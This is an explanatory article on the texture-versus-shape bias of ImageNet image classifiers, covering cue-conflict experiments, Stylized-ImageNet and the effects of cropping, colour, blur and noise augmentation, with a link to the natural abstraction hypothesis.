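# Data augmentation and the texture-versus-shape bias of image classifiers

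## Shape, texture, augmentation and the natural abstraction hypothesis

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. Most photographs contain several cues, or properties that carry information about the class. A photograph of a cat, for example, shows both a cat's outline and its fur. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested which of these two cues a classifier relies on by making a picture with the contours of a tabby cat and the skin of an elephant. People call it a cat. ResNet-50, a standard network with fifty layers, labelled the unaltered photograph a tabby cat, but for the altered one it gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, with a lemur and a black swan in second and third place.

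Changing how the training photographs look, for instance by cropping them less severely, shifting their colours or blurring them, can change a network's preference between texture and shape even when its architecture stays the same. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that such changes moved this preference much further than a change of architecture did. This finding is relevant to the natural abstraction hypothesis, a conjecture from AI alignment research that very different learners should end up with much the same concepts.

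### How a network learns to label photographs

The photographs come from ImageNet, a collection used for a yearly recognition contest that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the version in common use has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. The organisers gathered candidate images from search engines and paid online workers to vote on whether each one showed the intended object. Each image has exactly one label, even if it shows other objects. A manual check of 1,500 test images found only five labelling errors.

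ImageNet's classes vary in how specific they are, and 120 of them are dog breeds. Two breeds can have the same outline and differ mainly in their coats, so a classifier has a reason to use fur that it would not have if it only had to tell dogs from cars. Hermann and colleagues suggest this as one possible source of the preference for texture.

Training starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The network takes in a batch of images and outputs a probability for each of the 1,000 classes for each image. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct labels more probable. A typical run goes through the whole dataset 90 times. Researchers then measure accuracy on images the network was not trained on, using either top-1 accuracy (how often the most probable class is correct) or top-5 accuracy (how often the correct class is among the five most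 probable). The procedure does not require the network to use shape, so it can learn to rely on any cue that yields the correct label.

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, the dominant type in this literature. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a simple example, VGG-19, which alternates two operations:

- In convolution, small filters slide across the image, each one responding wherever its own pattern of 3 × 3 neighbouring values turns up.
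- In pooling, the network replaces each 2 × 2 block of responses with the largest of the four, which halves the width and height of the map.

Later layers apply the same operations to the output of earlier ones, so the region of the original image that can affect a given unit, its receptive field, grows with depth. In VGG-19 it is 3 pixels wide after the first layer, 5 after the second, and 10 after a pooling step and a third layer. The receptive fields of units near the end can cover the entire image.

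Image classifiers can learn to use shape, but good accuracy may not require it. Geirhos and colleagues report results for BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 with restricted receptive fields. With receptive fields of 9 × 9 pixels, on images that are usually 224 pixels wide, a BagNet still reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, against 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. A window that size can hold a tuft of fur or a bit of edge but not an object's outline, so a large part of ImageNet can be classified without outlines.

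The main alternative is the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) adapted from language models in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, so a 224-by-224-pixel image yields 196 patches. It turns each patch into a vector, adds a vector for the patch's position, and passes the sequence through layers of self-attention, which lets every patch draw on information from every other. Distant parts of an object can therefore interact from the first layer, whereas in a convolutional network they can interact only in later layers, where the receptive fields are wide enough to cover both.

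### Shape and texture

Shape is the contours and spatial arrangement of an object, including the contours inside its silhouette. Global shape is the whole outline and layout, while local shape covers parts and short contours, such as an ear or the curve of a handle.

Texture is a stationary pattern, meaning that its statistics stay roughly the same across a region. Two patches of a photograph of gravel contain different pebbles, but they have similar average brightness, a similar spread of pebble sizes and a similar mix of edge directions.

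Gatys and colleagues turned the definition into a computation. Feed an image to a trained convolutional network and take one layer's responses, writing *F*<sub>ik</sub> for the response of filter *i* at position *k*. For every pair of filters, compute

*G*<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> *F*<sub>ik</sub> *F*<sub>jk</sub>.

The resulting table, the Gram matrix, records how strongly each pair of features occurs together, but not where, because the sum runs over all positions. To make a new texture, the researchers started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until its Gram matrices matched those of a source image. The result was almost indistinguishable from the source if the source was a texture, but an ordinary photograph kept its local pieces and lost its global arrangement.

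The line between shape and texture is blurred, mostly because it depends on scale. A single bottle is a shape, but many bottles side by side are a texture, and Geirhos and colleagues used such pictures as the textures of man-made objects. Navon figures, which psychologists have used since the 1970s, show this more clearly. In these figures, a large letter is made of many small copies of another letter, so an H can be the shape in one figure and the texture in another.

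The Gram matrix has the same problem. A simple classifier that used only the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, against 88.6% for the full network. The receptive fields at that depth are wider than the image, so a single feature may already represent a face or a wheel, and statistics over such features can include a good deal of shape information. The result therefore doesn't show that texture is nearly sufficient for classification.

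The computation also doesn't quite match what people see as texture. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) computed Gram matrices for 5,640 pictures that people had sorted into 47 kinds of texture, such as striped or woven. They then used an algorithm to group the pictures by the similarity of those matrices. Across twelve networks, the best grouping carried about 2.7 bits of information about the human categories, roughly half of the 5.5 bits that a perfect match would give. Experiments on classifiers therefore use a somewhat rough working definition of texture.

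### Augmentation, invariance and inductive bias

Data augmentation means making random changes to the training images while keeping their labels. Together with regularisation, the schedule and the optimiser settings, it makes up the training recipe, which is everything in training except the architecture and the original dataset. Each kind of augmentation makes some property of the image a poor guide to the label, so training pushes the network to ignore that property.

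Random cropping usually picks a window covering anywhere from 8% to 100% of the image's area, places it at random and resizes it to 224 × 224 pixels. This can enlarge an object to as much as 12.5 times its original area. Cropping is meant to teach the network that position and size do not matter, but it also has an unintended effect when the window contains only a cat's flank. The label is still "cat", so the network can lower its error only by recognising a cat from its flank.

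In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) found that random cropping raised a small ResNet's top-1 accuracy from 63.5% to 70.1%, a large gain. Shifting the image by up to 30% alone recovered most of the difference, which is odd because convolutional networks should cope with shifts by design.

Colour distortion randomly changes an image's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, which makes colour unreliable as a clue. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes SimCLR, a system that learns without labels by picking out two crops of the same photograph from among thousands of others. Crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, so a network might solve the task by comparing colour histograms and learn little about objects. Colour distortion prevents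 this, and stronger distortion raised the accuracy of a classifier built on SimCLR's features from 59.6% to 63.2%. In ordinary training with labels, stronger distortion lowered accuracy slightly, from 77.0% to 75.7%, presumably because colour helps identify some classes.

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Fine texture such as fur disappears first, while large outlines stay visible, so a network that has to label blurred images does better if it doesn't depend on fine detail.

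**Noise.** Like blur, adding an independent random value to every pixel damages fine patterns, but it obscures them with false detail instead of removing them. The network does better if it ignores variation from one pixel to the next and uses larger-scale structure.

If a network benefits from ignoring a certain change in its input, it may learn to ignore that change completely. Its output is then invariant to the change. For a network *f* and a change *T*, such as a shift to the left, invariance means *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for every image *x*. Equivariance is a weaker property that requires only that the output change in a corresponding way. A convolutional filter is equivariant to shifts, because moving a cat in the image moves the filter's responses along with it.

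Exact invariance is rare, so Bouchacourt and colleagues measure the degree of invariance. They take the distance *d* between a network's internal representations of an image and its altered copy, and the distance *b* between the representations of two unrelated images. The score is (*b* − *d*)/*b*, which is 1 when the alteration leaves the representation unchanged and 0 when the copy is as far from the original as an unrelated image is.

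On this measure, augmentation did less than its purpose suggests. Cropping and flipping slightly improved invariance to shifts and barely improved invariance to size. Most of the invariance the networks learned came from the variety already present in the photographs. Augmentation therefore encourages an invariance but doesn't guarantee it. These results concern shifts and zooms. They don't measure which cue a network uses when shape and texture indicate different classes, which is where Hermann and colleagues found the large effect.

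Many settings of a network's weights fit a million photographs about equally well. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency, before it sees data, to prefer some of these solutions over others. Convolutional networks have a strong inductive bias because their design builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears.

Vision transformers have far fewer built-in assumptions than convolutional networks and must learn most spatial relations from scratch. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that they scored a few percentage points below comparable ResNets when trained only on ImageNet with light regularisation. This disadvantage disappeared with training sets of 14 million to 300 million images. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) removes a further assumption by feeding a transformer single pixels without any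 built-in information about which ones are neighbours. It reports better results than with transformers that have this information.

Small local filters seem an obvious reason for a network to classify a cat with elephant-skin texture as an elephant. If they are the cause, the preference for texture is an inductive bias of the architecture, and a different architecture should remove it. If the preference instead comes from the photographs and how they are presented during training, the same architecture should be able to learn to prefer either texture or shape.

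### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A box of gas contains an astronomical number of molecules, each with its own position and velocity. To predict what the gas will do to the rest of a machine, an engineer needs its temperature, pressure and volume and almost nothing else. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that most of the world is like this. The post splits the hypothesis into three claims:

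1. *Abstractability.* For most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. For a gear in a gearbox, the summary is a single number, its angle of rotation.
2. *Human-compatibility.* These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language, such as "tree" or "car".
3. *Convergence.* A wide variety of other learners arrive at approximately the same summaries.

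The hypothesis appeals to alignment researchers because getting an AI system to respect what people care about requires some way to refer to those things inside the system. People care about trees and other people, not about arrangements of particles. If the third claim holds, the system will already have concepts close to the human ones.

The hypothesis allows for some differences. In the discussion under the post, Wentworth grants that a tribe near the equator may never form the concept of snow, but holds that anyone who does form it will form the same one. Wentworth also specifies that convergence concerns the structures a system uses internally, since two systems could give identical answers by different means. Later work gives the idea a mathematical form, the natural latent.

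People rely on shape to recognise a cat. If shape is a natural abstraction, a network that learns from more than a million photographs should come to rely on it too. But whether a network uses shape or texture depends heavily on how researchers crop, recolour and blur those photographs, which suggests that its concept of a cat depends as much on the training recipe as on what cats look like.

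## Tests that set shape against texture

Until 2018, the usual account was that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by shape. In this account, early layers find edges, later layers combine the edges into wheels and windows, and the last layers combine those into a car. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) gave decent evidence for this. It found that networks trained only to name objects in photographs became sensitive to small differences in shape and predicted people's judgements of shape on test images where earlier models had mostly failed. The networks could also name about 40% of silhouettes, which have no surface texture.

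Other results fitted the account badly. Networks did poorly on sketches, and they still recognised photographs after researchers destroyed the global layout and left little but texture. Geirhos and colleagues called the two positions the shape hypothesis and the texture hypothesis and set out to decide between them. Ordinary photographs are of little help because a cat's outline nearly always comes with a cat's fur, and a network can use either one to get the label right.

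### Taking one cue away

The simplest approach is to remove a cue and see whether recognition survives. Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of sixteen everyday categories. Five are animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five are vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six are household objects (chair, bottle, knife, oven, clock and keyboard). They made three altered versions of each photograph, one in greyscale, one with the object filled in black, and one reduced to lines by an edge detector. Another 48 images, three per category, showed texture alone. People and four networks trained on ImageNet then sorted everything into the sixteen categories, with these percentages correct:

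| Images | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Greyscale | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Silhouettes | 44 | 49 | 48 | 54 | 75 |
| Edges | 40 | 28 | 24 | 18 | 87 |
| Texture only | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

The networks scored perfectly on photographs and textures because the researchers kept only images that all four classified correctly, so the results on silhouettes and edges are more informative. ResNet-50 did better than the other networks on silhouettes but worse than all of them on edges, where its 18% was not far above the 6% expected from guessing.

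Geirhos and colleagues did not treat this apparently strong support for the texture hypothesis as decisive, because a line drawing differs from a photograph in much more than its lack of texture. It is almost entirely white, has no shading, and resembles hardly anything in the training photographs. A network might fail on line drawings because it cannot use shape, or because its features respond erratically to images with such unfamiliar statistics.

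Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) illustrate the second problem in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They gave forty outline drawings to VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16, and its first answer was wrong for every one. For fourteen of the drawings, its first or second answer was "envelope". Their explanation is that thin black lines on white look, locally, like a photograph of an addressed envelope.

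### Building pictures with two possible answers

A better test needed images that kept something like the statistics of a photograph while their shape and texture belonged to different categories. Geirhos and colleagues made such images with style transfer, which extends the Gram-matrix method of texture synthesis. The method takes a content image, here one of the 160 objects, and a style image, here one of the 48 textures, and feeds both to a trained network. From the content image it records the responses *C*<sub>ik</sub> of each filter *i* at each position *k* in a deep layer, which retain the layout. From the style image it records only the Gram matrix *S*<sub>ij</sub>. An algorithm then adjusts the pixels of a third image to make the following sum as small as possible:

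α Σ<sub>ik</sub> (*F*<sub>ik</sub> − *C*<sub>ik</sub>)² + β Σ<sub>ij</sub> (*G*<sub>ij</sub> − *S*<sub>ij</sub>)²

Here *F* and *G* are the responses and the Gram matrix of the third image, and the weights α and β set the balance between the two sources. In practice, the second term uses several layers. The first term reproduces the cat's contours, and the second adds the texture of elephant skin. Because a Gram matrix contains no information about position, the texture spreads across the white background as well as the cat.

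Sixteen shapes and sixteen textures give 256 combinations. The researchers made five images of each, for a total of 1,280, which was about as many as one person could judge in a session. In 80 of these images, the shape and texture come from the same category, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture, so only the other 1,200 count towards the score.

### How people and networks answered

Ten people each judged the whole set, which took 47 minutes per person. Each trial began with a small square, shown for 300 milliseconds to fix the gaze. The image followed for 200 milliseconds, and then a mask of random noise appeared for another 200 to limit feedback, the signals that later stages of the visual system send back to earlier ones. The four networks pass information in one direction only, so people with time for feedback would have had an advantage unrelated to shape or texture. Participants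 then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of sixteen icons.

The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. Participants were asked to report the category they saw and were told, "There is no right or wrong answer, we are interested in your subjective impression". They got feedback during practice, but on ordinary photographs, so it could not teach them which cue to follow when the two conflicted. Including the simpler tests and three control experiments, the study comprised 48,560 trials with 97 observers, none of whom took part in more than one experiment.

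A network outputs probabilities for 1,000 classes, much finer than the sixteen categories, so its output must be converted before it can be compared with a person's click on an icon. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) describe the conversion in *Beyond accuracy*, which reuses these images and human answers. They average the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in each category, so that the dog breeds give a single score for "dog", and compare the sixteen averages. Hermann and colleagues add the probabilities instead, which favours categories with many ImageNet classes.

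### The shape-bias score

Let *n*<sub>s</sub> be the number of conflict images for which the answer matches the shape, and *n*<sub>t</sub> the number for which it matches the texture. Then

shape bias = *n*<sub>s</sub> / (*n*<sub>s</sub> + *n*<sub>t</sub>).

A score above 50% means that the network's answers match the shape more often than the texture. For example, Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the standard way, and its answers matched the shape on 11.7% of the 1,200 images (about 140) and the texture on 48.4% (about 581). Its shape bias is therefore 140 / (140 + 581), a little over 19%. The calculation leaves out the remaining 479 images, 40% of the test, for which the network named some third category.

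In the original experiment, people had a shape bias of 95.9%. On the same images, all four networks followed texture more often than shape, with shape biases of 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

The gap between people and networks is large enough that many objections about details would not eliminate it. Geirhos and colleagues found the same preference for texture in a much deeper network, a very wide one and a compressed one. They also found it in a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different photograph collection, so the preference is not specific to ImageNet. Training can change it, since a ResNet-50 that they trained on restyled photographs mostly followed shape.

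The exact scores are less reliable. The original comparison used versions of AlexNet and VGG-16 from an older software library, Caffe. Hermann and colleagues report that when the original team tested versions from another library, PyTorch, AlexNet's score fell from 42.9% to 25.3% and VGG-16's from 17.2% to 9.2%. The drop for AlexNet is larger than the gap between any two neighbours in the original ranking. A ranking based on one trained copy of each architecture is therefore weak evidence about the architectures.

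The human score of 95.9% excludes answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. Many of the conflict images were hard to recognise. According to the figures in *Beyond accuracy*, the ten observers named the shape category on between 62% and 86% of the images, and on 78% on average, while ResNet-50 did so on 18%. (These figures include the 80 images without a conflict, which raises them slightly.) People rarely gave texture answers, so roughly a fifth of their answers must have matched neither cue.

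It is also unclear how far people's answers reflected a preference for shape rather than difficulty making out the texture. Two control experiments used the same images with different instructions. Ten people told to answer by shape responded almost exactly like those given neutral instructions, which suggests that people use shape by default. Another ten, told to ignore shape and answer by texture, still gave mostly shape answers. Geirhos and colleagues took this to mean that people find shape extremely difficult to ignore.

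That may be right, but Hermann and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that this last group named the correct texture only 14.2% of the time. In the earlier test, people were right 90% of the time with texture images that had not gone through style transfer. Either the shapes interfered or style transfer had made the textures hard to recognise, and the control cannot separate these two explanations.

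### Texture confined to the object

Baker and colleagues published their own conflict test in the same period and made the images more simply. They filled each of forty silhouettes, half of them animals and half man-made objects, with the surface of something else. One was a teapot with the dimpled surface of a golf ball, and another was a camel with zebra stripes. Pilot studies indicated that people had no trouble naming the shapes.

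Their counts don't clearly show texture bias, although their paper often appears beside that of Geirhos and colleagues as a second demonstration of it. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same group, also says that the networks classified such images by texture. VGG-19's top prediction, out of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, matched the shape for five images, the texture for four, and neither for the other 31. For example, it classified an airplane with an otter's fur as a hatchet, with "nail" and "hook" as the next predictions. The formula above gives a shape bias of 56%, but nine images are far too few for a reliable estimate.

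A comparison of the shape and texture labels alone can include all forty images, even those where a third label had a higher probability than both. Texture had the higher probability for 23 images and shape for 17, or 42.5%. This is a mild preference for texture compared with that of VGG-16, whose shape share was 17.2%.

The network favored shape over texture for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. It gave the texture label about the same average probability in both groups, between 3% and 4%, while the shape label averaged 17.9% for man-made objects and 1.75% for animals. Baker and colleagues offer two explanations based on the training photographs. One is that texture is a poorer guide to furniture than to animals, because sofas come in many fabrics while leopards' coats vary little. The other is that shape is a poorer guide to animals, because an animal's outline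 changes with its pose. If either is right, a network's preference depends partly on which cue was reliable for that kind of object in training, which a single score for the whole network does not show.

The background probably explains part of why the preference for texture was so much weaker here, though the two tests also differ in other ways, including the list of permitted answers. Baker's textures stop at the edge of the object, whereas style transfer spreads them over the whole picture. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) tested this by gradually fading the background texture in style-transfer images, and shape bias rose in every model as it faded. The paper measured the similarity of a network's internal representations instead of its labels, so the size of the effect does not carry over directly, but its direction is consistent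 with this explanation.

In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled object silhouettes with textures and showed the images to 32 people. People still favoured shape, and the networks' bias towards texture was weaker than in the main experiment, which used style transfer. The researchers thought the silhouette images were harder to interpret because they separate shape from texture less cleanly. But filling a silhouette removes every contour inside the object, which should make shape harder to use, so some of the texture bias in the main experiment probably comes from the amount of texture in the images.

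Baker and colleagues also tested what kind of shape their networks were responding to when shape did matter. They took silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly and altered them in two ways. In one version they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the global shape but kept many of the local contours. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. In the other version they kept the global shape and changed the contour locally. People had no difficulty with these, but the networks no longer classified them correctly. Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks have access to local shape but not to global shape. That is a strong conclusion to draw from two networks, AlexNet and VGG-19, but the experiment does expose an ambiguity in the conflict test, because a network that labels an elephant-skinned cat "cat" may be responding to the whole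 outline or only to the ears.

### Preference and sensitivity

A cue-conflict test measures which cue a network favors when shape and texture disagree. They rarely disagree in ordinary photographs, where a texture-biased network may be using shape all the time. Baker and colleagues call this the latency problem, meaning that a network may have usable information about shape that is hidden from the experimenter because another cue overrides it. A network with a shape bias of 22% might barely register shape, or it might register shape very well but give texture a little more weight.

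The shape-bias score is a ratio, so it leaves out sensitivity, which is how well a network can use a cue at all. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two models. One names the shape correctly on 8% of the images and the texture on 2%, while the other names them correctly on 80% and 20%. Both have a shape bias of 80%, although the first model names neither correctly on 90% of the images and the second always names one of them.

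The test has nonetheless become standard. It is part of model-vs-human, a public benchmark that compares classifiers with people, and Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, still use the human score of 0.96 as the target. They also point out that a model could score highly by identifying the shape in a few images and giving answers that match neither shape nor texture for all the others. Kim and colleagues have since rebuilt the images and the score, while *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* abandons forced conflicts.

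The ratio is most misleading when researchers use it to judge whether a change in training has worked. Suppose a network matches the shape on 12% of the images and the texture on 48%, for a shape bias of 20%. If a new training recipe cuts the texture matches to 12%, the shape bias rises to 50% even though the network still matches the shape on 12% of the images. Hermann and colleagues report both match rates alongside the shape bias, so readers can tell a drop in texture matches from a rise in shape matches.

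## Experiments that change the training images

To find out why networks follow texture, researchers keep the architecture fixed, change the training images, and repeat the cue-conflict test. One group repainted the photographs, another altered the usual augmentation, and a third imitated the way human eyesight develops. Shape bias increased substantially in all three cases.

### Repainting ImageNet

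In the most drastic of these experiments, Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet by redrawing every image in ImageNet in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. Each image kept its original label. A ring-tailed lemur keeps its outline and posture, but brushstrokes replace its fur. Because the painting was chosen at random, the brushstrokes carry no information about the class.

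The method behind the cue-conflict images would have taken far too long for more than a million photographs, so the researchers used a faster one, adaptive instance normalisation. A trained network processes both the photograph and the painting. Write *x* for one filter's responses to the photograph and *y* for its responses to the painting, with μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation over all positions. The method replaces *x* with

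*x*′ = σ(*y*) · (*x* − μ(*x*)) / σ(*x*) + μ(*y*).

The responses keep their spatial pattern, which preserves the layout of the photograph, but take on the mean and spread of the painting's responses. A second network turns the altered responses back into a picture.

A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary ImageNet. Its shape bias was close to that of humans in many of the sixteen categories, and AlexNet and VGG-16 gave similar results.

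The network may have merely become used to style transfer, since the test images were also made with it. This is less likely because training and testing used different style-transfer algorithms. The network trained on Stylized-ImageNet also gave more shape answers than the ordinary one in a control test that used object silhouettes filled with texture, which involves no style transfer. Still, a high score on these tests may not extend to every use of shape. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained on restyled images remained poor at detecting abstract shapes hidden in scenes.

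Geirhos and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 already trained on ordinary ImageNet, because this worked better than starting from random weights, and then trained it for 60 epochs (passes through the dataset) on the stylised version. The experiment therefore shows that training can reverse an existing preference for texture.

Geirhos and colleagues found that the network trained on stylised images reached 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ordinary photographs, while a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4% on stylised ones. They took this as evidence that shape-based features carry over well from one kind of image to the other, but some of the 82.6% may instead come from the first network's earlier training on ordinary photographs.

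Training on stylised images alone lowered top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both stylised and ordinary images gave 74.6%, and further training on ordinary photographs raised this to 76.7%, slightly above the standard network. However, the 81% shape bias is for the network trained on stylised images alone, so these figures don't show that one network can have both high shape bias and high accuracy.

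*Increasing Shape Bias in ImageNet-Trained Networks Using Transfer Learning and Domain-Adversarial Methods* (2019) repeated stylised training on four datasets and also reported a higher shape bias, without a gain in accuracy. But it augmented the stylised images more lightly than the ordinary ones and never cropped the stylised images to less than half their area. The cropping experiments below suggest that this difference alone could have raised shape bias somewhat.

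### How far small patches can go

Geirhos and colleagues also used BagNets to check whether repainting had removed the usefulness of texture. These networks combine evidence from small windows but ignore where each window lies. Each network was trained and tested once on ordinary ImageNet and once on the stylised version. The table gives top-5 accuracy in percent; guessing would give 0.5%.

| Network | Widest window (pixels) | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
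|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | whole image | 92.9 | 79.0 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 70.0 | 10.0 |

Accuracy drops by 23 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 69 on stylised ones when the model is limited to the smallest window instead of the whole image. Small windows are therefore far less useful on stylised images, where the ResNet-50, which can combine distant parts of an object, does much better than any BagNet.

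The stylised ResNet-50 may not use the whole outline. BagNet-33 classifies images using only 33 × 33 pixel windows, each about 2% of a standard image, yet it still puts the correct class among its top five for nearly half of the stylised pictures. Local shape, such as an ear or part of a wheel, can fit in a window of that size and evidently survives the repainting. A network could raise its score on the cue-conflict test by using such parts.

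### Cropping less severely

People don't learn to see from images covered in random brushstrokes, so Hermann and colleagues tried changes closer to what people encounter. They began with the random crop, which most training recipes already include. The standard version cuts away much of the picture and stretches or squeezes the rest by up to a third. They compared it with a centre crop, which always takes the middle of the photograph.

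| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | Top-1 accuracy, random crops | Top-1 accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Shape bias rose by 4.6 to 9.3 percentage points in all four networks, and each also classified shapes correctly more often. Shape bias stayed well below 50% in every network, so random cropping accounts for only part of the preference for texture.

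Some of these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Hermann and colleagues trained three ResNet-50s with centre crops, which scored 25.2%, 25.9% and 28.4%. The three differed in details such as batch size and whether training included mirrored images, but the spread suggests that a gap of about three points between two networks means little. The 4.6-point gain for VGG-16 would be weak evidence by itself, but the agreement among the four networks is more convincing.

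Two other results from Hermann and colleagues also suggest that the effect of random cropping is real. As they raised the minimum size of random crops in steps from 8% to 64% of the image, ResNet-50's shape bias increased. Networks trained with centre crops also had a higher shape bias than those trained with random crops throughout training, so the difference doesn't depend on when training stopped.

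### Colour, blur and noise one at a time

The next experiment tested six changes to the training images, one at a time, applying each to half of the images in every batch. Four of them alter the appearance of the whole picture: colour distortion, Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise, and Sobel filtering, which replaces the photograph with a map of its edges. The other two are rotation by a multiple of 90 degrees and cutout, which blanks out a patch. All networks were ResNet-50s trained for 90 epochs.

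| Added change | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | Top-1 accuracy, random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 25.2% | 76.6% |
| Rotation | 19.4% | 19.1% | 75.7% |
| Cutout | 21.4% | 20.3% | 76.9% |
| Sobel filtering | 24.8% | 25.1% | 71.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 25.2% | 29.6% | 75.8% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 33.3% | 76.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 30.7% | 42.2% | 75.6% |

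Noise had the largest effect on shape bias with both random and centre crops. However, augmentation did not always increase shape bias. Rotation made no difference with random crops, and rotation and cutout each lowered the score by about five or six points with centre crops.

Adding noise to the training images cut texture matches from 48.4% to 38.8% and raised shape matches from 11.7% to 17.2%. Sobel filtering, which turns an image into a map of its edges, cut texture matches by almost the same amount, to 38.9%, but raised shape matches only to 12.8%. Its higher shape bias therefore comes almost entirely from fewer texture matches.

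Hermann and colleagues write that the effects were stronger with centre crops. In their figures, noise added 17.0 points with centre crops and 11.2 with random crops, and colour distortion added 8.1 and 6.3. But blur added slightly less with centre crops than with random crops, and Sobel filtering added nothing.

*Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) also supports the result for noise. It found that diffusion models, image generators that learn by removing noise from pictures, have an unusually high shape bias when used as classifiers. It then tested whether the noise used in their training explains this, and concluded from the size of the change in shape bias that the noise is a crucial factor.

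### Combining the changes

No single change to a ResNet-50 trained on random crops raised its shape bias above 31%. Hermann and colleagues then combined the changes that had increased it. Each row of the table includes all the changes in the rows above it.

| Training | Shape bias | Shape matches | Texture matches | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
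| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + Gaussian blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + Gaussian noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + stronger augmentation | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| + longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

From the first row to the last, shape matches more than triple and texture matches halve, while the share of answers that match neither cue stays near 40%. The shape bias therefore did not rise just because the network failed to recognise textures, a possibility that the ratio alone could not rule out. The final network still names the correct shape on well under half of the images.

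The milder crop accounts for the largest step, 12.6 points. The last two steps introduce no new type of change. "Stronger augmentation" applies the same distortions to 75% of the images instead of 50%, and "longer training" uses 270 epochs instead of 90.

The comparison between the first and last rows is uneven because the standard network trained for only 90 epochs, while the network in the last row trained for longer. The standard network might also have moved towards shape with more training. In a different network, Inception-ResNet v2, texture matches peaked very early and then declined, with both random and centre crops. It is fairer to compare the two networks trained for 90 epochs, whose results, 19.5% and 55.2%, still fall on opposite sides of 50%.

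Each change adds something, but the combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains, although Hermann and colleagues describe the effects as additive. Colour distortion, blur and noise separately raised shape bias by 6.3, 5.7 and 11.2 points, a total of 23.2, while all three together raised it by 16.6. The row for blur needs some caution because its shape bias and both match rates are identical to those for noise alone in the earlier experiment, although the accuracies differ. This may be a coincidence or a copying error. The first and last rows don't depend on the blur row.

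The complete recipe lowered top-1 accuracy by 5.5 points, from 76.6% to 71.1%. Most of the loss came from the milder crop and the steps after it, and almost none from colour distortion and blur, so shape bias could be increased moderately, but not greatly, with little loss of accuracy. Stylized-ImageNet lies further along the same trade-off, with a shape bias of 81% and a top-1 accuracy of 60.2%. The loss is partly due to the test itself, because ImageNet has many dog breeds and a classifier that relies less on coats is worse at telling them apart.

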